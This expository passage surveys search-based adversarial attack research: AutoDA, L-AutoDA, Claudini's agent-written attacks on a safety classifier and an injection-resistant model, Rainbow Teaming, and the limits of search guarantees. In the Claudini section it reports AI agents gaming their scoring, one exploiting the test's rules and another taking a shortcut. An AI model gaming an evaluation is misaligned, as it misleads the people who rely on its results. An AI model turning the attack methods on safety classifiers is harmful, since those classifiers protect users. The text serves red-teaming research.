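A list of the dog app's failures might hold thousands of photographs. A program could replace the list with one instruction, to brighten the ground until the label changes, and would also cover future photographs.

A program can be much shorter than the solution it generates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduces FunSearch, which evolves programs by having a language model rewrite the better ones. For one mathematical problem, its best construction contains more than 200,000 vectors, but the program that generates them is only a few lines long.

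People can also read a short program. An earlier program for the same problem had raised the best known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the FunSearch team read it, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. Searching only for symmetric constructions then raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had understood the first result.

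A short attack program may describe only how to search for an attack, without identifying the weakness that makes the attack work. "Brighten the ground" identifies the weakness it exploits. "Make small random changes and keep the ones that help" is just as short and works on many classifiers, but it identifies no weakness, and the attacks it finds may belong to many different families. The following studies discovered only programs of this second kind.

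### AutoDA: 125 billion random programs

Fu, Dong and colleagues, in *AutoDA* (2022), searched for programs that attack image classifiers using only the labels they return. They had first posted the work as *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their starting point was that two hand-designed attacks, the Boundary attack and the Evolutionary attack, have nearly the same structure and differ mainly in a short stretch of arithmetic. AutoDA fixes the structure as a template and searches only for the arithmetic, which is the `generate` step here:

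```
x ← an image that the classifier already mislabels
while queries remain:
    candidate ← generate(x, original, random noise)
    if candidate is still mislabelled and is closer to original:
        x ← candidate
    adjust the step size
return x
```

The attack starts with a mislabelled image and moves it towards the original while trying to keep the wrong label. The change is less visible when the final image is closer to the original. AutoDA scores a program by dividing the final distance by the starting distance. If the first image is 10 units from the original and the last is 0.18 units away, the ratio is 0.018.

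Fu and colleagues wrote the `generate` step in a small language with ten basic operations on numbers and vectors, and no loops. The language can express the Boundary attack's step. They drew programs at random instead of evolving them. They biased the generator toward programs with few unused statements, and gave every program the precomputed distance and direction between the two images.

Most random programs are still useless, so two tests remove them before they use any queries. A program fails the first test if it does not use all three of its inputs, and the second if its steps do not bring the image closer to the original. Over 50 runs, AutoDA generated about 125 billion programs. The first test rejected 45.475% of them and the second 54.497%, which left 0.028%, or about 35 million.

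The runs were allowed 25 billion queries in total, about 700 for each surviving program. This was feasible because the target was a small network that only told two CIFAR-10 classes apart. It could process more than 60,000 images a second on one graphics card, so all the queries would take that card about five days. Each program first ran for 100 steps, and only the best in each batch then ran for 10,000.

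The two best programs have 10 and 13 statements. Fu and colleagues tested them on much larger networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where they easily beat the Boundary attack. On CIFAR-10, they also reduced the size of the image changes faster than the strongest hand-designed attacks for roughly the first 7,000 queries, but their final changes were slightly larger than those of one such attack, Sign-OPT. The 2021 preprint described the programs' performance as comparable to or better than that of the best existing methods, while the published version describes it only as "comparable".

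Fu and colleagues conclude that the expert designs are close to optimal within their search space, but the evidence for this is thin. The Boundary attack is in that space, but it was far from the best program there. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, both strong baselines, do not fit the template because they estimate which direction to move in instead of taking a random walk. The best ratios from the 50 runs were very similar (mean 0.01797, standard deviation 0.00043), but this does not show that the search had reached a limit, because random searches of equal size tend to end at about the same level whether or not much better programs exist.

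The programs worked on networks that the search had never used. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than the transfer of a single image, because a program queries the new classifier and finds a fresh attack there, while an image evolved on one classifier fools another only if the two share a weakness. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) applied the same idea to the one-pixel attack, which normally starts from scratch on each image. Its programs carried over to other classifiers and, the paper reports, often needed about a tenth as many queries as existing attacks.

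### L-AutoDA: a language model writes the variants

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept a random-walk template and AutoDA's rule for adjusting the step size, but used evolution instead of drawing programs at random. GPT-3.5 wrote ten initial programs. In each generation, it combined pairs of programs and sometimes made small changes to a single program, and the search kept the candidates with the smallest average distance. The search went through about 200 candidates in 20 generations.

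The fitness came from only eight CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries each. Guo and colleagues then tested the winning program on 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if the remaining distance was below 0.5. The table gives the success rate, followed by the median distance:

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14.7%, 1.74 | 26.2%, 0.95 | 65.5%, 0.37 |
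| HopSkipJump | 9.2%, 2.02 | 16.1%, 1.25 | 24.6%, 0.86 |
| L-AutoDA | 0%, 1.53 | 0.5%, 0.59 | 80.3%, 0.29 |

At 5,000 queries, L-AutoDA had the smallest median distance but almost no successes. Its distances varied little from image to image, so most were still just above the limit of 0.5, while the Boundary attack had already succeeded on the easy images and was far from the limit on the hard ones. With a limit of 0.6, more than half of L-AutoDA's attacks would have succeeded by this point, compared with fewer than half of the Boundary attack's. The slow start also reflects the fitness function, which measured distance only at the end of the run and so did not reward speed.

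The comparison omits AutoDA, the most relevant baseline, so the results do not show that a language model with selection finds better programs than random sampling does. Guo and colleagues also did not have GPT-3.5 write 200 independent programs and keep the best, which would have isolated the contribution of evolution. HopSkipJump also performed surprisingly poorly, given that Fu and colleagues had ranked it among the strongest hand-designed attacks. Its settings may not have suited this test.

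Reading the winning program helps more than the success rates in judging how new it is. It proposes the next image as:

> x₁ + s(d + d/m) + s(n + s·n/m)

Here x₁ is the current image, d is the difference between the original and x₁, n is random noise, s is the step size and m is the larger of the lengths of d and n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise has a length of about 55, which is roughly the greatest possible distance between two such images. Dividing by m therefore shrinks the extra terms so much that, at normal step sizes, they change the proposal by less than 2%. The proposal is approximately x₁ + s·d + s·n, a small step towards the original plus some noise. The Boundary attack also combines a step towards the original with noise.

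People designed the template and the step-size rule, and the instructions to GPT-3.5 listed the inputs and suggested the operations. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the Boundary attack, which dates from 2018. Guo and colleagues nevertheless say that the model produced the algorithm from scratch, without human intervention.

### Agents with a library of earlier attacks

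*Claudini* (2026) targeted language models rather than image classifiers and gave the search more freedom. An AI coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published attack methods with their results, and a script that scored any new method on a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, wrote a new method, ran it and used the outcome to decide what to try next. Each new method joined the pool of methods the agent could build on. The loop resembles evolution, with the agent both selecting and varying the methods, but it has no fixed population. All the attacks need white-box access.

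One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the team then tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of these, while the best methods from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. Because there were only 40 requests, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 33–63% for the earlier method and 65–90% for the best new one. The team also used these 40 requests to choose which method to report from each run, so the 80% is somewhat optimistic. It is the best of 100 versions, though the 47.5% is also the best of 33.

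The earlier methods had done better than the agent's on the one request used for development, so the agent's methods gained their advantage because they worked better on new requests. Methods developed on other models and an artificial task also worked against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. The best of them succeeded every time against that model, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

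Tuning alone does not explain these gains. The team ran an automated search over the settings of 25 earlier methods, with 100 trials for each, and the agent's best method still reached a loss about ten times lower on the artificial task. Access to the library mattered a great deal, however. In another experiment, agents started with only one earlier method, although they could still use the internet. These are the lowest losses they reached, where lower is better:

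| Agent | All 33 methods | One method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

With the reduced library, both agents did worse than a conventional program that reached 1.41 by tuning the published attacks. Even the 2.12 was not purely Claude's invention, because Claude had found another published method online.

The team traced the origins of the successful methods and found that most of the progress came from combining parts of published attacks. Most versions differed from an earlier one only in their settings. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned getting a stalled search moving again, a general problem in optimisation. At least one of these ideas was new only to this type of attack, since the paper cites a 2003 handbook for it. The team saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty but suspects the set-up was partly responsible, because the agent had to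 run a complete attack to test each idea and could not try out half-formed ones.

The agents also exploited the scoring. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving its method and started getting around the test's rules, such as by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest. Its score on the development request improved a lot, but its success on the held-out requests did not. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that scored very well on the artificial task but did worse than the tuned earlier methods in a realistic test. Held-out tests are essential because a search over programs can exploit any gap in its fitness function, just as Rainbow Teaming's prompts exploited quirks of a safety classifier.

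### When is a better program a new attack family?

People, too, improve attacks through recombination and tuning. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), for example, describes a variant of a well-known evolution strategy that uses its queries more selectively. It can run 80% more generations on the same budget, and after automated tuning it reached a 100% success rate. The improvement is useful, but it gives no reason to think the attack exploits anything new in the classifier.

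A new program creates a new attack family only if its attacks work differently from the known ones. Suppose an old program fools a classifier on 50 of 100 images and a new one on 80. The new program might exploit a different weakness on the extra 30 images, or it might exploit the same weakness on images that were too hard for the old program within its budget.

Giving the old program more queries would help to separate the two explanations. If it catches up, as the evolved static did with the CPPN patterns once the search ran longer, the new program is probably just faster. Another test is to train the classifier on the old program's attacks and run both programs again. If the new one fails as well, both probably relied on the same weakness. If it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have only partly removed the old weakness, and a more efficient search could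 still find what remains.

Differences between the programs' code also don't show whether they exploit different weaknesses. The two *Claudini* runs against the safety classifier produced very different methods with similar success rates, and both may have exploited the same weakness. But a single random walk can exploit the background in one photograph and the texture of an animal's coat in the next.

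FunSearch produced a more informative kind of result, because the symmetry that people found in its code was a property of the mathematical problem, and they could use it without the original program. A similar discovery about a classifier would be that it treats pale ground as evidence of a wolf, which would predict failures on photographs that no search has tried. The winning formulas of AutoDA and L-AutoDA contain no such statement, and the family tree of *Claudini*'s methods describes the history of the algorithms, not the models they attack. To find such a weakness, an analyst would have to run the attack program on many inputs, collect the attacks and work out what they have in common.

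## The cases compared: how attacks are grouped and explained

The table sets the seven cases side by side. AutoDA draws its candidates at random, and the other six evolve them.

| Case | Target | What the search varies | Fitness | What keeps results diverse | Judge | What researchers learned about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | LeNet, AlexNet | whole images | confidence in a class | one elite per class | people, who see no object | it relies on parts and colours more than on whole objects |
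| One-pixel attack | image classifiers | one pixel's position and colour | confidence in a wrong class | competition with one parent, later fitness sharing | the photograph's original label | vulnerable pixels cluster, and differ between networks |
| DeepHyperion | digit classifier, simulated car | pen strokes, roads | closeness to failure | grid of measured properties | the original digit, the edge of the lane | thin, left-leaning 5s and sharp bends often go with failure |
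| MADRID | football team | starting positions | regret | grid of ball positions for each reference policy | goals | it passes to offside players and sprints all the time |
| Rainbow Teaming | chat models | prompts | a language model's comparison of two replies | grid of named risks and styles, wording filter | GPT-4, Llama Guard | nearly every combination of risk and style has a prompt that works |
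| *Manifold of Failure* | language models | prompts | harm score | grid of two scales | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | one model fails almost everywhere, another in patches |
| AutoDA | image classifiers | attack programs | share of the starting distance left | nothing | a changed label | very little |

The archives group attacks by class, stroke thickness, ball position or attack style, which a person or program can assign before anyone knows why an attack works. None of the cases groups attacks by cause. Dong and colleagues rightly argue that attacks with different behaviour can expose different weaknesses, but such attacks can also expose the same weakness many times.

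Most of the last column therefore comes from what the researchers did after the search, such as deleting parts of an image, moving a pixel or watching replays. They did less of this in the two language-model cases, and those findings are mainly about where or how often the models fail.

The judges also differ in how much they have to interpret. A goal needs no interpretation, whereas a judge has to read a chatbot's reply to decide whether it is harmful. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming on cybersecurity prompts. Their automatic judge counted every prompt in the archives as a success on all four target models, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94% of them. Such errors matter most when the same judge also guides the search, as in *Manifold of Failure*.

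One version of Rainbow Teaming looks for trivia questions and, like MADRID, compares the target with another system. It checks the target's answers against a larger model's, so that failing to answer an unanswerable question doesn't count as a weakness.

### Four definitions of an attack family

Testing whether attacks work in the same way, and so form one family, takes a lot of effort. Researchers therefore often group them by something easier to observe.

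The easiest way to group attacks is by labels chosen in advance, such as "role play" in Rainbow Teaming's grid. These categories overlap, and Samvelyan and colleagues note that nearly identical prompts in many cells can reveal a failure that doesn't depend on the category. If a prompt works under ten labels with hardly any changes, probably none of those labels explains why it works.

Another option is to cluster similar inputs. Similarity can come from shared ancestry, as it partly did when one evolutionary run produced similar images for several kinds of lizard. A pattern that recurs across separate runs is better evidence about the model, because those runs have no common ancestors. Nguyen and colleagues found that images LeNet classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, while those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. They saw similar features in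 50 other runs. The image encoding may favour bars in general, but that can't explain why the two digits got different bars.

A family can also be a connected region of successful attacks, where one attack can change gradually into another and fool the model all the way. For the dog app, the snow under a dog might slowly turn into a white rug while the app keeps answering "wolf". Munshi and colleagues use "basin" more loosely, for a block of neighbouring cells that fail. This is looser because two prompts in adjacent cells have similar scores for indirectness and authority, but may have nothing else in common.

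Under the last definition, attacks belong to the same family if they share a cause in the model, such as the dog app's reliance on pale ground. Establishing such a cause requires an experiment, and the number of families still depends on how broadly the analyst describes the cause. Attacks that form one family under "the app relies on the background" might form three under narrower descriptions such as "the app relies on pale ground." The narrower description is more useful if fixing the problem with pale ground doesn't fix the other background failures.

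### MoCo-EA: paths between attacks

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, searched for continuous paths between attacks on image classifiers. They had white-box access and used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. Running it twice on the same photograph from different random starts gave two changes, δ₁ and δ₂, that both fooled the network. A curve then joined them:

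> B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) c + t² δ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from δ₁ to δ₂, and the control point c determines how it bends. The program starts with c halfway between the two changes and then moves it to raise the average loss along the curve. It also scales back or clips any point on the curve that exceeds the allowed size of change.

In an invented example, two colour values may each change by up to 8 units. If δ₁ is (8, 0) and δ₂ is (0, 8), the midpoint of the straight line between them is (4, 4), which may be too weak to fool the network. If c moves to (8, 8), the midpoint of the curve is (6, 6), which may be strong enough.

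Kim and colleagues tested single images and pairs of images. For a pair, each end of the curve was an attack on one of the two images, and the points in between had to succeed on both. The table gives the share of points along the curve that succeeded on ImageNet, averaged over 25 images or pairs, when each colour value could change by at most 4/255 of its range.

| | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
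| One image | 100% | 100% |
| Two images of the same class | 98.9% | 35.0% |
| Two images of different classes | 99.0% | 33.5% |

For a single image, the curve was unnecessary. An attacker could blend the two changes in any proportion and still fool the network.

For pairs, Kim and colleagues conclude that the connection is not a trivial result of interpolation. They report that on the straight line between attacks on two images of the same class, 66.9% of the points worked on the first image, 68.0% worked on the second, and 35.0% worked on both. This means 99.9% worked on at least one (66.9 + 68.0 − 35.0). So points near each end of the line worked on only one image, and those in the middle worked on both. On the curve, nearly all the points worked on both images.

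These changes may all be nearly the same. The published formulas limit the points on the curve but not c itself, so 30 steps of roughly 0.01 each could move c by up to 0.3 in each colour value, about 19 times the limit of 4/255. Clipping could then make the change almost identical along most of the curve, in which case the experiment would have found one shared attack rather than a long path through many different ones. Measuring how much the clipped change varies along the curve would show whether this happened.

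The ImageNet test also used only Egyptian cats and Labradors. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change instead of on each value, only 62% of the points on the curves succeeded on both images when the two were from the same class, and 78% when they were from different classes.

Kim and colleagues report that the curves "transfer" better than their endpoints, where "transfer" means working on other images, not on other models. On CIFAR-10, an endpoint fooled the network on 20% of unseen images, while at least one of 50 points on the curve did so on 35%. But the second figure counts success in any of 50 attempts per image. An average point on the curve succeeded on about 25%, a much smaller improvement over the endpoint.

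They also used the curve for crossover in an evolutionary attack, taking the best point in each half as the two children. On ImageNet, replacing ordinary crossover with this method raised the success rate from 83% to 100% and cut the average number of generations from 457 to 1. Selection can contribute little in a single generation, so most of the gain probably comes from the gradient steps inside the new crossover, which the ordinary version lacked.

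### When everything is connected

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that nearly all inputs with the same label are connected, which would make connected regions a poor way to separate attack families. They took pairs of images that a network confidently assigned to the same class and checked the loss for that class along the straight line between them. Where the loss was high, they adjusted the point with the highest loss until its loss was low, then drew a straight line from the new point to each image, repeating the process if necessary.

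A low-loss path connected every pair of images tested. One pair consisted of a photograph of a real golf ball and a photograph of a revolver that had been altered until the network classified it as a golf ball. Such a path existed even in an untrained network with random weights.

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that this is a general effect of having many dimensions. They divide the space of inputs into small cubes and draw on percolation theory, which originally described the structure of porous materials. In a space with more dimensions, each cube has more neighbours, so it is harder to block every route between two cubes with the same prediction. They assume that the predictions in different cubes are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

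If the conjecture holds for the dog app, all the photographs it calls "wolf", including those of real wolves, form one connected region. Kim and colleagues limited the size of the change, which makes the region smaller, but their attacks on a single image were still almost always connected.

The height of the barrier on the straight line may be more informative. Between two real images of the same class, the loss peaked at 2.27 on average, compared with 5.82 between a real image and an attack. An analyst could group attacks that have only low barriers between them, but the groups would depend on the cutoff chosen for "low", just as clusters do.

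### From an archive to an explanation

None of the seven cases covers every step from an archive to a tested cause, though most of the steps appear in at least one case.

1. **Remove duplicates.** The analyst keeps one attack from each set of near copies and notes which cells the copies filled. This rules out a count inflated by repetition. It can't catch attacks that look different but work in the same way.
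2. **Run each attack again.** This rules out luck, provided the analyst ignores the scores that got the attack into the archive. An attack that works half the time has a 6% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four, but only a 0.1% chance in ten out of ten. Reruns don't expose a judge that makes the same mistake every time.
3. **Strip each attack to its necessary parts.** The analyst removes one part at a time and leaves it out if the attack still works. This rules out parts that merely happened to be there. Nguyen and colleagues did it with the repeated elements in their images, and they note that psychologists use the same technique to learn which features people use to recognise objects. It works on programs too. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* reports that without their unused operations, AutoDA's two best programs shared a short sequence of steps, and that the older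 Boundary attack contains a similar one.
4. **State a hypothesis.** It should name a property of the model and say which inputs will fail and which won't. A hypothesis rules out nothing until the analyst tests it, and "the app struggles with unusual photographs" is too vague to test, because almost any failure would fit it.
5. **Predict new attacks and harmless controls.** The new attacks contain the suspected cause but otherwise differ from those in the archive. If they don't work, the hypothesis was only a description of the archive. The controls are similar inputs that should cause no failure. If the judge reports failures on these as well, the hypothesis is wrong or the judge is.
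6. **Test transfer.** The analyst tries the attacks on other models. If they work there, they don't depend on a quirk of one model's weights.
7. **Repair the model and search again.** A repair aimed at the cause should stop the whole family, including attacks that the analyst kept out of the training data, and have much less effect on other families. The new search rules out a repair that blocks only the stored attacks.

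### Forty cells and three families

In this invented example, an analyst tests the dog app with MAP-Elites. A graphics program draws the dogs and adds a little random noise to each picture. A judging program counts a failure whenever the app answers anything but "dog". The search fills 40 cells, and every elite counts as a failure.

| Step | Finding | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 9 are near copies of others | 31 |
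| Run each attack ten times | 7 succeed in fewer than eight runs | 24 |
| Strip to necessary parts | 12 need pale ground, 5 need a low camera, 2 need either one and 5 need a grey coat | 24, in three families |
| Check controls | the grey dogs are huskies, and the app says "husky" | 19, in two families |

To strip the attacks, the analyst puts grass under each dog, raises the camera and makes the coat brown, one change at a time. The order matters for the two scenes that need either pale ground or a low camera. If the analyst adds the grass first, the low camera still fools the app, so the ground seems irrelevant. Raising the camera first makes the camera seem irrelevant instead. Trying both orders shows that these scenes belong to both families.

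The grey-coat family results from a fault in the judging program, which accepts only the word "dog". The family looks convincing because its five scenes are all different, succeed in every run and depend on one clear feature. The analyst finds the fault by checking the controls, which are ordinary photographs of huskies. The app calls these "husky" too, and the judging program also marks these correct answers as failures. Retraining the app on these "failures" would have taught it to stop naming the breed.

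The analyst then predicts that dogs on white sand, which are not in the archive, will also fool the app. They do in 18 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 when the same dogs stand on dark soil. After the analyst retrains the app with correctly labelled dogs on pale ground, a new search finds hardly any failures that depend on pale ground, but failures that depend on a low camera are as common as before. This suggests that the two families have different causes. If both had disappeared, they might have been one family.

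### Why transfer doesn't identify the weakness

An attack that works on several models probably exploits something they have in common, since a quirk of one model's weights is unlikely to recur in the others. But the common element can be the program that judges the answers, rather than a weakness in the models. The husky pictures would count as a successful attack on any app that correctly names the breed, because the same judging program would mark each correct answer as a failure.

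Even a real attack can succeed on two models for different reasons. A photograph of a white dog on snow may fool one model because it treats pale ground as evidence of a wolf, and another because it cannot pick out the dog's outline against the snow. Replacing the snow with grass fixes both errors. A black dog on snow would separate the two explanations, because its outline is clear and only the first model should still get it wrong.

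Rainbow Teaming evolved prompts against Vicuna, which derives from Llama 2. Those prompts rarely worked on Llama 2-chat but usually worked on the unrelated Mistral. These results seem to reflect differences in the strength of safety training more than a weakness inherited from Llama 2.

Failures in the same cell are weaker evidence than transfer, because each model's archive has its own prompt there. Munshi and colleagues found 28 cells in which all five of their additional models failed, whereas fewer than one would be expected if each model's failing cells were scattered at random. But those cells could hold 140 different prompts, and the overlap doesn't show that any of them works on a second model.

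The best test of a shared weakness is to make the same repair to both models. If training the models on photographs of dogs on pale ground stops the attacks on both apps, and the same amount of training on other dog photographs doesn't, the apps probably share the weakness.

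## Why search cannot promise a stronger attack

An analyst needs an attack before they can break it into parts, replay it or repair the model. Sometimes a search finds none, or none better than the attacks already published, and the analyst has to decide how much to conclude from that result.

### A lower bound without an upper bound

Let F* be the highest fitness of any allowed input, which is the worst failure the model has. A search scores some of the allowed inputs and reports the best. The argument about what this establishes is short:

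1. Every candidate that the search scores is an allowed input.
2. The best of some allowed inputs can't score higher than the best of all of them, so the best score found is a lower bound on F*.
3. An upper bound on F* would be a claim about every allowed input, including those the search never tried.
4. The scores of the inputs it tried don't fix the scores of the rest, unless the analyst knows something more about the model.

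Photograph C got the dog app to 0.90 confidence in "wolf", so the app's worst failure is at least 0.90. If a different search had stopped at 0.40, it would have established only that the worst failure is at least 0.40, which is equally true of an app that calls some untested dog a wolf with a confidence of 0.99. (Even the lower bound assumes that the score is right, so the analyst should first rule out luck and errors by the judge.)

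A search is guaranteed to do at least as well as the known attacks if it starts from the best of them and never discards its best candidate. Search sometimes beats the known attacks, as *Claudini*'s agents did, but even a perfect search can't guarantee a stronger attack, because there may not be one. For example, if a harm score stops at 1.00 and a known attack already reaches it, nothing can score higher.

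Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that most of 12 defences that had passed weaker tests failed against attackers who adapted to them. On a selected set of scenarios, their evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so the effort was hardly equal, but the result shows that failures existed where the search had found none.

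### Convergence without a deadline

A theorem in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) seems to offer more. It concerns a standard evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are strings of bits. The probability that the algorithm holds the optimum approaches 1 as the number of generations grows if it keeps a copy of the best candidate it has ever seen, but the algorithm never converges without that copy.

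The proof depends on mutation being able to turn any string into any other. Suppose each bit flips with probability p, and a candidate of l bits differs from the optimum in H of them. One mutation then produces the optimum with probability:

> p^H × (1 − p)^(l − H)

This probability can be extremely small, but it is never zero. So there is some ε > 0 such that every generation has at least a probability ε of producing the optimum, whatever the population looks like. The probability that the search has not produced it after t generations is at most (1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Once the algorithm finds the optimum, the saved copy prevents it from being lost. Without that copy, each generation also has some chance of destroying the optimum, so the algorithm repeatedly finds and loses it. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extended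 the theory from bit strings and lists of numbers to arbitrary search spaces.

The theorem gives no useful limit on search time, because ε can be extremely small. Suppose all ones scores slightly higher than all zeros in Sudholt's 30-bit test problem. A search that keeps one candidate and has settled on all zeros still has a one in 2 × 10⁴⁴ chance, as before, of reaching the optimum with each mutation. At a million attempts per second, that takes more than 10³⁰ years on average, whereas trying all 2³⁰ strings in order would take about 18 minutes.

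Rudolph made the same point in his conclusion, calling knowledge of convergence "not of practical interest" because anyone can enumerate a finite space in finite time. Enumeration doesn't help with prompts either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 pieces.

Some searches don't meet the theorem's conditions. The one-pixel attack builds its children from the differences between candidates. If all 400 candidates become identical, every difference is zero and every child is another copy, so the search stays at that pixel however long it runs. Separately, when scores are noisy, a search that keeps its highest-scoring candidate may replace the true optimum with a weaker candidate whose score was raised by noise.

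### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked whether some search algorithms are better than others when nothing is known about the problem. They considered a finite set of inputs and every possible way of assigning scores to them. If all these assignments count equally, then any two algorithms A and B that each try m different inputs have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores:

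> Σ P(scores | F, m, A) = Σ P(scores | F, m, B)

The sums run over every possible fitness function F. Averaged over all of them, a search that moves towards higher scores does no better than one that moves towards lower scores.

A case with three inputs shows why. Each input either makes the model fail or doesn't, so there are eight possible models. If one search tries inputs 1 and 2 and another tries inputs 1 and 3, each finds a failure in six of the eight models. Their results differ only when input 2 alone fails, which only the first search finds, or when input 3 alone fails, which only the second finds. Choosing the next input based on the last result wouldn't help, because when all eight models are equally likely, the result for input 1 carries no information about the other inputs.

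Real models aren't arbitrary tables of scores. Making a photograph slightly brighter usually changes the app's confidence only slightly, and evolutionary search relies on this kind of regularity. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces all possible problems with equal probability, but they argue that structure justifies an algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and the algorithm uses it. They also point to versions of the theorem that average over kinds of structure instead of single functions, with the same result. Preferring evolution to another search therefore takes a more specific reason than that language models have structure. One such reason, which an analyst can check, is that similar prompts get similar scores and the chosen mutation makes similar prompts.

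The objection is therefore right that evolutionary search can do better than guessing on real models. In the football study, for instance, mutating earlier finds beat drawing new random positions. But a guarantee still needs an assumption about the target, and a good record on other models doesn't supply one. Success is especially doubtful against a model that developers have retrained on evolved attacks, since the training removed the failures that were easiest to find.

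Wolpert and Macready also proved that, on a single fixed problem, an algorithm's past scores give no basis for predicting how it will do next unless one assumes something about how the algorithm relates to the problem. A search that hasn't improved for 5,000 queries may have found the model's worst failure, or it may be stuck.

### Zero failures in 15,000 tries

Random sampling does give an upper bound, but on how often the model fails rather than on how badly. If a share p of inputs makes the model fail, the chance that m independent random inputs include no failure is:

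> (1 − p)^m

With m = 15,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.0002. So if 15,000 independent samples produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.02%, or one in 5,000, with 95% confidence. Had the true rate been higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have come out clean. (A handy shortcut for the bound is 3/m.)

The next table shows what a clean test can miss:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 15,000 samples | Failures per billion requests |
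|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 1,000 |

A model that fails on one request in a million would almost certainly pass the test, but a service with a billion requests a day would see about 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million samples without a failure, and no number of samples lowers it to zero. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the samples. A deliberate attacker doesn't draw inputs at random and may need only one that works.

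Even the 0.02% bound doesn't carry over to results such as the 15,000 evolved queries that produced no failing cell on GPT-5-Mini, because this calculation assumes independent samples and evolved offspring resemble their parents. In an extreme case, 15,000 candidates might descend from 100 starting prompts, with all 150 members of each lineage failing or passing together. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and the bound would be about 3%.

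Selection pushes candidates towards model failures, so an evolutionary search that finds none could be stronger evidence of safety than a random sample that finds none. How much stronger depends on how reliably the search finds failures when they exist, which a result with no failures can't measure.

### Attacks that no budget can reach

More queries address only one of the reasons that a search might miss an attack. These four quantities can all differ:

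> best found ≤ best reachable ≤ best representable ≤ best allowed

Running the search longer can close the gap between the best attack it has found and the best one it can reach. The other two gaps depend on the search's design.

The representation decides which inputs the search can express. If the program that draws the dogs has no setting for a collar, the search will never discover that a red collar makes the app answer "wolf". *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested one digit classifier on 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. Known attacks fooled it on 10 of these images by changing at most three pixels, and the paper proved that the other 90 were safe from three-pixel changes. With at most six pixels changed, known attacks fooled it on 54 images. A search limited to three pixels would therefore never fool the classifier on 44 of those 54, however long it ran.

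Variation determines which expressible inputs the search can reach from its current candidates. A language model that rewrites prompts may never produce certain wordings, even though the archive could store them. Other inputs are reachable only in theory. For example, an attack might need three changes at once, none of which raises the score on its own. If each change has a 1% chance of occurring in a given mutation, the search will need about a million attempts.

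Descriptors affect which candidates survive long enough to improve. Mouret and Clune note that many candidates, perhaps infinitely many, can fall in the same cell, where only one survives. Photograph D, for instance, lost to C. If one more change to D would have produced an attack with a score of 0.99, discarding D removed the shortest route to that attack. Adding camera height as a third descriptor might have saved D, but someone would have had to think of including it.

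A search can find an attack and still discard it because the fitness function gives it a low score. The dog app's fitness is its confidence in "wolf". A photograph of a dog that the app labels "sheep" with 99% confidence is a serious failure, but its fitness is at most 0.01, so the search would discard it in favour of a correctly labelled photograph with a slightly higher confidence in "wolf". A fitness function that rewarded any wrong label would catch this failure, but not one that the judge marks as correct.

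### Proof for a few pixels

An upper bound requires reasoning about all the allowed inputs, including those no one has tested. Researchers can do this for small image classifiers when the allowed change is narrow enough. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) developed a verifier called Calzone for few-pixel attacks, which extend the one-pixel attack to a handful of pixels. For a given image, it tries to prove that changing up to a certain number of pixels, to any values, cannot alter the classifier's answer.

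A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them. Instead of checking each one, Calzone checks larger blocks of pixels. It lets every pixel in a block take any value and calculates a limit on how far the classifier's scores can move. If the correct class still scores highest within that limit, changing any five pixels in the block cannot change the classification. One successful check of a 30-pixel block, for example, covers 142,506 choices.

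Every set of pixels that the attacker could choose must fall within at least one block. Deng and colleagues give a small example with four pixels, numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8, in which the blocks must cover every pair. The blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. If the check fails for a block, Calzone splits it into smaller blocks and checks those. Once a block has only as many pixels as the attacker can change, Calzone uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slow method that either proves the block safe or finds an attack.

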